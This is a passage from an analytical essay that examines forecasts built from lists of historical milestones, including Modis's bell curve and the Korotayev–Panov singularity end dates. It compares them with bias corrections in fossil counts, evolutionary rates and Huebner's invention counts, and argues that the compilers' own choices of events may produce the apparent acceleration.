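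### The 2025 revision

Modis moved his forecast for the next milestone from 2038 to 2033 by counting the 38 years from 1995 instead of 2000. In 2022 he wrote that no new milestone had appeared in 25 years, although under the exponential trend five should have appeared between 2009 and 2021. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars.

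After ChatGPT and its rivals spread, Modis redid the study in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only human history, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. It draws on four lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, one by Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that Modis obtained from ChatGPT, checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them, John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe, and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions, and Modis assumes they tacitly approved the rest.

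This is a narrower base than the thirteen lists of 2002. Modis supplied the dates for Boyer's list, co-wrote another and edited a third. ChatGPT learned from existing texts, so its list probably reflects the timelines any modern compiler would consult, along with their biases.

Modis again sorted the events, now 128 in total, into geometric bins, this time using the average date of each cluster as the milestone. This gave 14 canonical milestones. The one with the most events, number 11, combines 19 events around modern physics. Its date, 1896, is an average, so the First World War is dated 18 years too early. Modis then repeated the analysis with the 56 "major" events, those that appear at least twice in the data.

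The results are nearly the same whether the fit uses all the events or only the major ones. With all the events, the bell curve peaks at milestone 13.75, and the next two milestones come in 2052 and 2092. With only the major events, it peaks at 13.71, and the dates are 2050 and 2085. Modis presents this as a sign that the result is robust, but he also explains that the two must agree because the major events appear several times in the full set and largely fix the dates of its clusters. The curve also follows the data closely (R² = 0.985), but the first eight points all lie within 4% of the bottom of the scale, so only the last five are useful for testing its shape.

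Modis's new forecast keeps his bell curve for the pace of change but moves its peak. It means that nothing as important as the internet will happen between 2023 and 2050. AI arrived ten years before the date he had given earlier. The 28 years between the internet and AI were closer to the 38 his bell curve had predicted than to the 13 predicted by an exponential, which counts in his favour. But that gap was also shorter than any earlier one on his list, even though he had concluded in 2002 that the pace of change had peaked around 1990.

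Modis had found a peak in the same place in 2002 when, as a cross-check, he fitted the bell to 13 "critical transitions" from a book by Richard Coren. That peak fell around 1860, which he considered good agreement with his own.

| List | Milestones | Last milestone | Fitted peak at milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coren | 13 | Digital electronics and computing | 12.83 |
| Modis, 2002 | 28 | Internet, human genome | 27.89 |
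| Modis, 2025 | 14 | AI | 13.75 |

In all three cases, the peak falls just before the last entry. Every list speeds up almost to its end, so no data point lies beyond the peak, and the downward half of the curve comes entirely from the formula. Each added milestone moves the peak forward.

Modis has also changed AI's place on the curve. Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, put AI on the declining side, with a somewhat smaller contribution than the internet's. Two years later he made its contribution slightly larger. Both figures are projections, because AI's score depends on the date of a future milestone.

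The dates of recent milestones matter a great deal, and they depend on judgement because Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap after the internet would be 17 years, compared with about 26 years at the peak of his fitted bell curve.

The 2025 list can also be used to test the assumption that milestones are equally important. In 2002 Modis wrote that if several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. His clusters contain very different numbers of events, yet he gives them all the same weight. The table compares his scores with scores that apply his summing rule, counting each event he names as one unit of importance.

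| Milestone | Date | Years to next | Events named | Score with equal importance | Score with summed importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1458 | 311 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 9 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.16 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.07 |

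With summed importance, complexity grew fastest in the twentieth century before the internet, and its growth rate has since dropped by more than half. Summed importance is no better a measure, since Modis also chose how many events to name. But changing one assumption moves the date of the peak by decades.

Modis finds some support in population figures. On his fitted curve, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did, and a newborn takes roughly that long to grow up and contribute. He does not regard this as proof. The complexity peak always falls near the end of the list of milestones, so it will follow any late-twentieth-century peak by a few decades.

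### Forgetting, and Modis's two replies

Modis himself raised the main objection to his method. In a 2012 book chapter, he describes a woman who told him he should have listed Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the internet was. He adds that fewer events stand out in collective memory the further back we look, and that "this by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Modis writes in his 2025 paper that the book's editor vehemently objected to the passage, which was published anyway. The 2025 paper includes social media in milestone 14, "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

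His first reply, that the greatest events do not fade, is plausible for fire, farming and writing, which any compiler would include. But an event's date can be lost even when people still know it was important, and his measure uses only dates. The origin of spoken language moved from 2.2 million years ago in the older canonical list to about 270,000 in the 2025 one, fire from 325,000 to 700,000, and agriculture from 19,200 to about 10,000. The reply also doesn't cover great inventions that left no trace that can be dated.

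The second reply is that the forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that nobody has forgotten a supremely important event from so recent a period. That is probably true, so missing ancient events would have little effect on the forecast. But it also means that the 700,000 years of history add almost nothing to the case for a peak. The six milestones have five gaps between them, and the bell curve has three adjustable constants, which leaves very little data to test the curve. For those five centuries, having too many events to choose from is a bigger risk than forgetting one.

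## Curves fitted to milestone lists, and the dates on which they end

Modis fitted a bell curve to his milestones and got a peak. Other researchers have fitted a hyperbola to similar lists and got an end date, the year in which the curve becomes infinite. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented such a calculation at a Moscow seminar in November 2003. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the social scientist Korotayev fitted one formula to both Panov's list and Modis's, and concluded that a simple law has governed the pace of evolution and history for about 4 billion years.

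### From intervals to rates

Kurzweil's chart shows the gap between each event and the next. Panov turned the gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, so that a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02 events a year. Korotayev then fitted the formula

rate = k / (end date − t)^β

where t is the year of the event, and k and β are constants. He chose the end date that gave the smallest squared errors. His "Modis–Kurzweil" list consists of the 27 canonical milestones that Kurzweil reprinted from Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet.

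| List | k | β | End date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Both values of β are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops it. Since the rate is one divided by the interval, the formula then becomes

interval = (end date − t) / k

With k near 2, each interval between turning points takes up about half of the time left before the end date of 2029. The interval is about 100 million years when 200 million years remain, 1,000 years when 2,000 remain, and a century when 200 remain, as in 1829. Because the intervals keep halving, infinitely many turning points fit in before 2029.

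The value of k depends partly on a convention, the point in each interval to which the rate is assigned. Korotayev uses the start. If one uses the middle, the same events give a k closer to 1 than to 2.

The next table gives Panov's list with the dates Korotayev used, which are midpoints where Panov gave a range. The last column shows each interval as a share of the time left until 2027.

| Event | Date | Years to next event | Share of time left |
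|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion | 63% |
| Oxygen crisis, cells with nuclei | 1.5 billion years ago | 950 million | 63% |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million years ago | 315 million | 57% |
| Rise of the reptiles | 235 million years ago | 169 million | 72% |
| End of the dinosaurs, rise of the mammals | 66 million years ago | 43.5 million | 66% |
| Spread of the apes | 22.5 million years ago | 18.1 million | 80% |
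| First hominids | 4.4 million years ago | 2.6 million | 59% |
| First stone tools | 1.8 million years ago | 1.15 million | 64% |
| Fire, Homo erectus | 650,000 years ago | 250,000 | 38% |
| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 | 69% |
| Neanderthal culture, burials | 125,000 years ago | 85,000 | 68% |
| Advanced hunting tools, art | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 | 74% |
| Farming | 10,500 years ago | 5,000 | 48% |
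| Cities, writing | 3500 BCE | 2,850 | 52% |
| Iron Age empires, Socrates, Buddha | 650 BCE | 1,164 | 43% |
| Fall of Rome, spread of Christianity and Islam | 515 CE | 985 | 65% |
| Printing, first manufactures | 1500 | 335 | 64% |
| Steam power, telegraph | 1835 | 115 | 60% |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | 53% |
| Collapse of the Communist bloc | 1991 | | |

The shares average about 60%, more than the 53% that a k of 1.886 implies. The difference comes from dropping β, because an extra 0.01 in the exponent adds up over eight powers of ten.

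Panov used a slightly different method, assuming that the time left before the end date shrinks by a constant factor from each event to the next. He found a factor of 2.67, which means that each interval takes up 63% of the time left. From the same events, he calculated an end date of 2004.

### What an R² of 0.999 measures here

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts when he first saw these lists and still has many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated their events. He changed his mind because the fits were close and the two lists agreed with each other.

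R² compares the scatter of the data around a curve with the total spread of the data. Korotayev's fits work with logarithms, so ratios are what count. In the Modis–Kurzweil list, the intervals range from 6 billion years to 45 years. Their logarithms (to base 10) have a standard deviation of 2.48, so a typical interval is about 300 times longer or shorter than the average one. Around the fitted curve, the standard deviation is only 0.083, which means that the curve typically misses an interval by about 20%. This gives

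R² = 1 − (0.083 / 2.48)² ≈ 0.9989

R² is high mainly because the list covers an enormous range. An error of 20% is respectable, but much larger errors would hardly have lowered R². An interval can't be longer than the time left, and a compiler who wants an entry for every era will leave few very short intervals. If each interval were a random share of the time left, anywhere from 10% to 90%, the standard deviation around the curve would be about 0.25, and R² would still be about 0.99. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* fits the same hyperbola to technological transitions over the past 40,000 years and reports an R² of 0.99, along with "noticeable fluctuations" in the pace of progress.

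The fits show that the pattern is not exponential in ordinary time, and Korotayev is right to correct Kurzweil on this. But events spread evenly in log time, the null model for Kurzweil's chart, also produce a hyperbola, with β exactly 1 and the compiler's present as the end date. The curve's shape could therefore come from either a law of history or the way people choose milestones, and any difference between them would have to be in the end date.

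Choosing the end date that gives the best fit raises R² a little further. Counting back from the wrong year bends the most recent points away from the line, and adjusting the year straightens them. The table shows how well the curve fits the Modis–Kurzweil list at different end dates, with β fixed at 1 and k refitted for each date.

| End date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 |
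| 2200 | 0.9963 |

A curve ending at any date in the 21st century fits the milestones almost perfectly, including one ending in 2000, the year from which Modis counted back. Moving the end date by a century changes the time from the invention of farming to that date by only about 1%, so the older events barely constrain it.

The recent events fix the end date only loosely, because each interval between events gives a different one. Multiplying an interval's length by k gives the time from its start to the end date. With a k of 2.054, the interval that begins in 1950 gives 2042, the one from 1900 gives 2003, the one from 1775 gives 2032, and the one from 1461 gives 2106. The interval that begins with the fall of Rome, which Modis dates to 560, gives 2411.

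### How independent the two lists are

Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, compiled their lists without knowing of each other's. Korotayev compared their sources and found no overlap. Modis used only works in English. Panov's 30 references were 18 works by Russian scientists, nine Russian translations of Western works, and three works in English. Korotayev used the earlier Russian version of Panov's paper for the comparison because the English version added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis also used.

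The Modis and Panov lists also differ in their events. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

But this part of the lists hardly affects the end date, which depends mainly on the last 40,000 years. In that period, each of Panov's eight events up to 1950 has a counterpart on Modis's list: early art, farming, writing, the age of Socrates and Buddha, the fall of Rome, printing, steam power, and a turning point that both date to 1950. Modis adds only techniques for starting fire and modern physics. The next event is in 1991 on Panov's list and 1995 on Modis's. The lists agree on the end date because they contain nearly the same recent events. Panov and Modis used different reference books, but both relied on the standard periods of European history, so their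 events are not independent.

The similar values of k are not surprising either, because k depends on how many events a compiler lists. Panov's 20 entries run from 4 billion years ago to 1991. If he had spread 10 entries evenly in log time over the same period, k would have been about 1.15, and with 100 entries it would have been about 5.9. Two authors who each list 20 to 30 entries will get a k near 2.

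The end date also depends on the fitting method. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) refitted both lists with a different technique.

| List | Panov's method | Korotayev's method | Bellina and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | | 2029 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | 2004 | 2027 | 2016 ± 3 |

Part of the difference for the Modis–Kurzweil list comes from a dating error. Modis counted back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count his dates back from 2020, which puts the transistor in 1970 and the internet in 2015. Counting from 2000 moves their end date from 2058 to 2038. For Panov's list, the three methods give dates up to 23 years apart, so it is partly by chance that Korotayev's own results differ by only two years.

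Korotayev also compares the lists with world population, whose fitted curve ends in 2026 or 2027, though he grants that the match of dates is largely a coincidence. He sees a deeper link in a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew about 2.8 times from one of Panov's turning points in human history to the next. A larger population has more potential inventors, so breakthroughs should come faster as it grows. In his slides *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2020) reports a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of events. But any two series that rise hyperbolically towards about the same year will correlate this closely, whether or not one causes the other.

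### Does the end date follow the compiler?

If a milestone list merely reflects how people remember, the curve fitted to it should end near the time the list was compiled, whereas a real law should give the same end date whenever the list was compiled. All the fits so far use lists from around 2000, and an end date near 2030 is consistent with both explanations, so these fits cannot distinguish between them.

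Schmidhuber's list, in which the main chapters of history halve in length towards 2040, has the same difficulty. Each interval is exactly half of the time left, which corresponds to a k of 2. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* allows an error of about 10% on each date, but some entries are too broad even for that. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, should be accurate to within 64 years. But it combines the Mongol Empire, which was at its height in the 13th century, with the Renaissance, Western printing, the Reformation, which began in 1517, and the start of the Scientific Revolution.

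In the same paper, Schmidhuber also finds that the intervals between milestones in computing halve. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, and the theory and first working machines followed after another century. The World Wide Web came half a century later, in 1990. Schmidhuber extended this series to a radical change by 2015 and a convergence between 2030 and 2040. Schmidhuber (2007) added entries for about 2020, when many computers would have more raw power than a brain, and about 2030, when machines might begin to improve themselves without limit.

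A neural network won ImageNet, a large image-recognition contest, in 2012 and ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so a radical change came at about the time Schmidhuber forecast. This is better evidence than a fit to the past, because he could not choose the event with hindsight. But it is only one forecast, and someone who expected a big change in computing every few decades would have done about as well.

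Schmidhuber's imagined historian of 1525 shows how a habit of memory could shape an earlier list. The historian has three dates, 1444, 1492 and 1516. If the gaps keep shrinking by the same factor, these are enough to calculate where they converge:

end date = last date + (last gap)² / (previous gap − last gap)

The gaps are 48 and 24 years, so the end date is 1516 + 24² / 24, or 1540. But under Korotayev's law, turning points about 500 years before 2029 come roughly once every 245 years, so a list from 1525 should rarely contain two events from the previous century, let alone three.

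If old lists converge on their compilers' time, habits of memory and selection are enough to produce the pattern, and modern lists are no evidence for a law. History could still have accelerated, since a real trend and a bias can coexist. If lists from 1700 and 1800 instead converge near 2030, the pattern would be hard to call an artifact, because no compiler of that time could have aimed at that date.

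Few old lists are available for this test, and a short one would be weak evidence. Suppose a list drawn up in 1947 had turning points at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The last two gaps are 1,649 and 650 years, which gives an end date of about 2170. This is more than 200 years after the list was drawn up and about 140 years after the date from Korotayev's fits.

But four dates cannot fix an end date even to within two centuries. Moving the third turning point from 1000 to 1200 changes the end date from about 2450 to 2002. The table shows each interval as a share of the time left under three possible end dates.

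| Interval | End date 1947 | End date 2029 | End date 2170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4500 to 550 BCE | 61% | 61% | 59% |
| 550 BCE to 1100 | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| 1100 to 1750 | 77% | 70% | 61% |

The shares are most even for 2170, but all nine lie within the 38% to 80% range of Panov's list. Such a list would show that the intervals shrank, but they could be converging on the compiler's own present, on 2029 or on a much later date.

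Korotayev mentions two actual calculations that predate Panov's. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), the American historian Henry Adams calculated two end dates, 1921 and 2025. The first is 12 years after he wrote, as we would expect if the date were an artifact, and the second is close to Korotayev's own results, so the essay can support either side. In 2001, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko calculated an end date of 1981, which had already passed.

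### Reading the end date as a slowdown

Taken literally, the curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list implies that milestones should follow the internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, with infinitely many more before the end of 2029. Whether milestones have occurred on this schedule depends again on who chooses them. Modis counts one since 1995, AI in 2023, but someone more impressed by recent progress in AI could easily count three.

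In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, the historian and psychologist Nazaretyan (2017) expects a decisive turning point for the planet around the middle of this century. He relies on what he calls independent calculations by the Australian economist Graeme Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil. Korotayev objects that Snooks never tried to calculate an end date, that Kurzweil took the pattern for an exponential curve, which has no end date, and that Panov's calculation gave 2004.

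Nazaretyan also uses the curve to argue against outside causes such as meteorites, volcanoes and climate change, because the great transitions, he writes, followed one another "as if there were a schedule". But the end of the dinosaurs is on both lists, and Modis's entry for it includes an asteroid collision. The timing of an asteroid collision does not depend on the evolution of life on Earth. If its date fits the curve, the more likely explanation is that almost any date would fit.

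Korotayev takes the end date as a sign that acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, which he thinks began a few decades before 2027. He does not expect the pace of change to explode. His main evidence is world population, which followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s and then departed from it. He puts the turning point for both population and world output at 1973. He also points to Grinchenko, who treated the years after 1981 as a period of deceleration, and to Panov, who later studied a slowdown in science and technology. The physicist David LePoire gives possible reasons for a slowdown, such as costlier energy, limited natural resources and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics.

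Expecting a slowdown is more sensible than expecting infinitely many milestones in 2029, but the slowdown does not come from the fitted curve, which rises faster and faster until its end date. The curve implies only that the pattern must break before then, not when it will break or whether a slow decline, a steady pace or a collapse will follow. Korotayev fills this gap with population data, so his conclusion depends on how well population growth parallels the pace of milestones.

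Bellina and colleagues similarly object that these simple growth models leave out the limits, such as scarce resources, that would slow a system down. The end date therefore has almost no connection with when a slowdown would happen.

### A combinatorial model with the same curve

A law of accelerating milestones would be more convincing with a mechanism behind it. Bellina and colleagues take one from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argued that new things arise by combining existing ones. A system with M elements can form single elements, pairs, triples and so on, up to one combination of all M. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, so the model gives a combination of i elements a weight of α^i, where α is between 0 and 1. Adding up all combinations gives

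rate of new elements ∝ (1 + α)^M − 1

With three elements and an α of 0.1, for example, the three single elements contribute 0.3, the three pairs 0.03 and the triple 0.001. The total is 0.331, which is 1.1³ − 1. For larger M the −1 is negligible and each new element multiplies the rate by about 1 + α, so milestones come faster as they accumulate.

In continuous time, this rule leads to

rate = 1 / (ln(1 + α) × (end date − t))

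which is Korotayev's formula with k equal to 1/ln(1 + α). Fitting the model to the two lists gives an α of 0.67 for Modis–Kurzweil and 0.84 for Panov. The corresponding values of k are 1.95 and 1.64, against Korotayev's 2.054 and 1.886.

So a real process could produce the curve, but the fit does not show that this process did. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assume that any combination of earlier ones could matter. The transistor and the telephone plainly contributed to the internet, but it is much harder to see how the rise of the reptiles contributed to the fall of Rome. The model also fits any list that is evenly spread in log time, and α then measures how many events the compiler included.

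The model is more useful for what it shows about infinity. The end date appears only if time is continuous. Suppose the rate changes once a year instead, according to

next year's rate = rate + ln(1 + α) × rate²

In the yearly version of the model, each year's rate is finite, so the next year's is too, and the rate never becomes infinite. Bellina and colleagues argue that the end date is a product of the continuous approximation, because real events come one at a time. This is correct, but the yearly version still grows explosively. With the α of the Modis–Kurzweil list, a rate of two milestones a year rises to about 10 million a year within five years.

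Bellina and colleagues use a stepwise version to forecast the next milestones in 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 comes after their end date of 2058, they conclude that the forecast continues past the singularity. With Modis's dates counted from 2000, the milestones move to 2025 and 2045, and the end date to 2038. But each jump between milestones in this version is about a third shorter than the one before (45 years, 30, 20, 13 and so on). The jumps add up to about 133 years, so the forecast does converge, in 2103 by their dating and in 2083 with the corrected dates. The version also assumes a slower acceleration than Modis's list contains, because the intervals between his milestones have shrunk by about half at each step.

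The same combinatorial rule need not produce an end date. Bellina and colleagues also applied it to US patents, treating each patent as a combination of the patent office's technology codes. The number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes increased at a steady pace until about 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially over time, with no date on which it becomes infinite. The milestone model produces an end date because every new milestone becomes an ingredient for the next, while in the patent model a new patent adds nothing to the stock of codes.

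## Fossils, evolutionary rates and inventions: records where the bias has been measured

Researchers have rarely corrected milestone lists for bias. But palaeontologists, evolutionary biologists and historians of technology have a similar problem with their records, in which counts or rates often rise towards the present, and they have tried to work out how much of the rise is real. Some of these trends remained almost unchanged after correction, while others shrank to a single jump or disappeared.

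### Fossil counts and the pull of the recent

Counts of known animal groups usually rise towards the present. In the 1970s the palaeontologist David Raup described one reason, the pull of the recent. Compilations of the fossil record list the first and last appearance of each genus (a group of closely related species) and count it as present at all times in between. Biologists know living animals far more completely than extinct ones, which lengthens the recorded ranges of genera alive today.

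Suppose two clam genera both left fossils 40 and 30 million years ago and none since. One still lives in the sea, so its recorded range runs to the present. The other died out 2 million years ago, but its recorded range stops at 30 million years ago. Both were alive 10 million years ago, but the count for that date includes only the first. A larger share of genera survive today from more recent dates, so the counts for those dates miss fewer. The count therefore rises toward the present even if the true number of genera never changed.

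The effect once looked large. Some palaeontologists attributed to it up to half of the increase in marine genera over the past 66 million years. In a standard database, 47% of living bivalve genera (clams, mussels, oysters and their relatives) with a fossil record appeared to have no fossils from the last few million years, so their recorded ranges reached the present only because they are still alive.

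A 2003 literature search reduced that figure to 5%. Of 958 living bivalve genera and subgenera with a fossil record, 906 have fossils from roughly the past 5 million years, and leaving out the other 52 barely changes the curve. Most of the supposed bias came from inconsistent names. The database recorded genera as generations of palaeontologists had used them, but biologists had since split many of these into narrower ones. Just assigning the fossil species to modern genera cut the figure to 9%. The search also added 144 living genera to the fossil record, but biologists had described 120 of them before 1969, so the change owed little to new discoveries.

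Young rocks might preserve more fossils or attract more study, but the same test on an interval of similar length that ended 66 million years ago gave a comparable answer. Of 135 bivalve genera that lived through that interval, only 13% have left no known fossils from it. The rise in bivalves since then is probably real, although small, fragile shells are easier to recover from younger sediments, which are softer.

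### Land vertebrates: from an exponential to a step

Earlier studies argued that the diversity of four-limbed land animals grew exponentially, perhaps tenfold in the last 100 million years. Close, Benson and colleagues (2020), in *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates*, tested this with 60,859 fossil finds from 14,023 species, leaving out flying animals. They found that the area of the world that yields fossils also grows exponentially towards the present, while the area of habitable land does not. A larger area contains more species, so the count rises with it. Changes in the area sampled explain up to 67% of the changes in the number of known species.

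To remove the effect, Close and colleagues divided the record into intervals of about 10 million years and grouped neighbouring fossil sites within each interval into regions of similar size. They then estimated how many species each region would show if all regions had been equally well sampled. The exponential rise disappeared, and regional diversity instead stayed within limits for tens to hundreds of millions of years. It jumped two- to threefold after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs and has not risen since. Global diversity could still have grown if regions became more different from one another, though Close and colleagues think that unlikely.

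Correcting the bias changed the shape of the curve as well as its height. This matters for milestone lists because forecasts based on them depend on the curve's shape. A forecaster might extrapolate an exponential, but would have less reason to extrapolate from a single jump 66 million years ago.

The older curves also counted families, which are groups of related genera, from a compendium about 30 years old. *Near-Stasis in the Long-Term Diversification of Mesozoic Tetrapods* objects that palaeontologists define families by inconsistent and subjective criteria, and that nobody knows how these criteria vary between periods. Milestone lists such as Kurzweil's, which includes the telephone, electricity and radio, have the same weakness because what counts as one milestone is also decided subjectively and inconsistently.

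Correcting for sampling bias does not always flatten a record. Barnosky, Carrasco and Davis (2005), in *The Impact of the Species–Area Relationship on Estimates of Paleodiversity*, adjusted counts of fossil mammals from western North America for the area sampled. Some well-known peaks were artifacts, but others remained after the adjustment.

Studying only survivors creates a bias in the opposite direction. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, consider groups of species that split and die out at constant average rates. Groups that split slowly at first often vanish, so the survivors tend to be those that happened to split quickly early on. They therefore show fast early growth followed by a slowdown, although the average rates never changed. Milestone lists also favour survivors, such as writing or cells with nuclei, so this effect may hide some acceleration.

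### Why rates look faster over short intervals

Evolutionary biologists calculate rates by dividing by time, as Korotayev and Panov do with milestones, and this has long caused problems. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared several hundred measured rates of change in the size and shape of animals, from breeding experiments to fossils, and found that rates were higher over shorter intervals. Because most short intervals are recent, evolution appears to have sped up enormously.

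Biologists often measure such rates in darwins:

rate = (ln of later size − ln of earlier size) / interval in millions of years

Suppose an animal's teeth evolve to be larger at a constant rate of 0.1 darwins, or about 10% per million years. A biologist has samples from 10 million, 1 million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 years ago and from today. Comparing two samples gives a typical error of 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, or about 5%, because the samples are small and come from slightly different populations. The error doesn't depend on the time between the samples. The measured change in the table is the square root of the sum of the squares of the true change and the error.

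| Interval (years ago) | Length in years | True change | Typical measured change | True rate (darwins) | Typical measured rate (darwins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million to 1 million | 9 million | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 million to 100,000 | 900,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 to 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.0009 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
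| 1,000 to today | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 50 |

The measured rate rises 500-fold, but the true rate does not rise. In the last three rows, the numerator is almost entirely error. That error stays constant while the interval shrinks, so the measured rate grows in proportion to 1 divided by the interval, which is a hyperbola.

In 2024 the biologists Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu traced the pattern in a range of data sets to errors of this kind. When they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the intervals, the plots looked much the same.

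Real fluctuations have a similar effect. If a species' body size wanders up and down at random, an interval four times as long brings only about twice the net change, so the average rate halves. The short-term changes are real, but they do not mean evolution is faster now than it used to be.

A milestone rate is an extreme case, because it is always one event divided by the length of an interval. Plotting the rate against that length therefore gives a perfect hyperbola, whatever events the compiler lists. Plotting it against the date gives a hyperbola only if the gaps between events shorten in proportion to the time left, as they do on any list spread evenly in log time. Counting the events in intervals of equal length is a better method, but it requires many events. With 28 dates over billions of years, nearly all the intervals would be empty.

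This problem affects estimates of world output much less, because the recent changes are far larger than the errors in the figures. But booms and collapses average out over the long intervals between early estimates, so a century of fast growth in the distant past would not show.

### Huebner's count of inventions per head

The record of inventions has enough entries to count by the decade. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took a list of 8,583 important events in science and technology from a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he used the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and defined the rate of innovation as the number of events per year divided by world population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, each advance would make people more productive and the rate per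 head would rise exponentially, and that if it had a limit, the rate would follow a bell curve.

He fitted a bell curve that adjusts for population growth:

rate = k₁ × P^k₂ × exp(−k₃ × [P^k₂ × (t − 1832)]²)

P is the world population in billions, t is the year, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants. With a constant population, the rate would peak in 1832. Population growth makes the bell curve higher and narrower and delays the peak to 1873. The actual rate was highest earlier, in the decade centred on 1845.

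The formula gives about 16 events a year per billion people at the peak. By 2005 the figure was seven, about the same as in 1600 (Adler 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*, New Scientist). Huebner's curve falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages in 2024. He compared technology to a tree on which people had already found most of the main branches, such as transport and energy, leaving the twigs and leaves. He calculated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

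Those percentages depend on the future part of the bell curve, where Huebner had no data. The claim that 15% of all technology remains requires a figure for the total, which depends on how fast the curve will fall. He also compared only two shapes, a bell and an exponential. His figures do not rule out a rate of invention per person that falls for a while and then levels off or recovers, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise it again.

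The yearly number of events on the list roughly doubled between 1873 and 2005. The rates per head correspond to roughly 23 events a year in 1873, when the population was about 1.4 billion, and 45 in 2005, when it was 6.4 billion. Because the population grew more than fourfold, the same list shows acceleration if one counts events per year and decline if one divides by population.

Part of the decline may also come from the book's limited size, since its editors want to cover every period. If they gave each decade the same number of entries, the rate per head would fall exactly as fast as population rose, however inventive people were. Recency bias has the opposite effect. Huebner notes that the list includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and says that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. But nobody has measured how strictly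 the editors chose in each period, so we cannot tell from the list which effect is larger.

### The replies to Huebner

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and no basis for measuring innovation. That criticism is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own milestone chart, which uses a few dozen events where Huebner used thousands. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He added that only some of these have followed exponential trends. His proposal avoids having to decide which events matter, though someone must still choose the capabilities.

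John Smart, who ran a non-profit group that studied accelerating change, accepted the count but argued that it misses more and more innovation. He said progress increasingly happens "under the hood", in computation that nobody records as an invention. His example, reported in *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), was that a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but run on very different technologies. Huebner answered that a change too small for historians of technology to notice "is probably a minor event".

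Smart's argument implies that recent events are less likely to be recorded than earlier ones, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about milestone lists. This could be true, but he offered no measurement of the unseen innovation, and without one the argument could be used to explain away a decline of any size.

Modis also expected a decline, though a slower one. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, attributes Huebner's result to a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. If population grew mostly in countries where few people had the education or money to invent, innovations per person would fall even if each inventor were as productive as before, so the decline need not reflect a limit to technology.

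### Patents and lists that stop earlier

Huebner anticipated the point about poor countries and checked his result against US patents per US resident. Each patent is a definite unit, and the inventors and the population both belong to one rich country. The rate peaked in 1916. Bailey reports that it had fallen by half by 1985 and was back to 75% of the peak in 1999. Smart added newer figures and found it at 95% of the peak.

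The recovery continued, and Brookings' *Patenting Prosperity* found that US inventors were patenting at the highest rate since the Industrial Revolution. Huebner had interpreted the patent record as a bell curve nearing its end, but the decline turned out to be temporary. His count of world events may still be right, but the patent data no longer support it.

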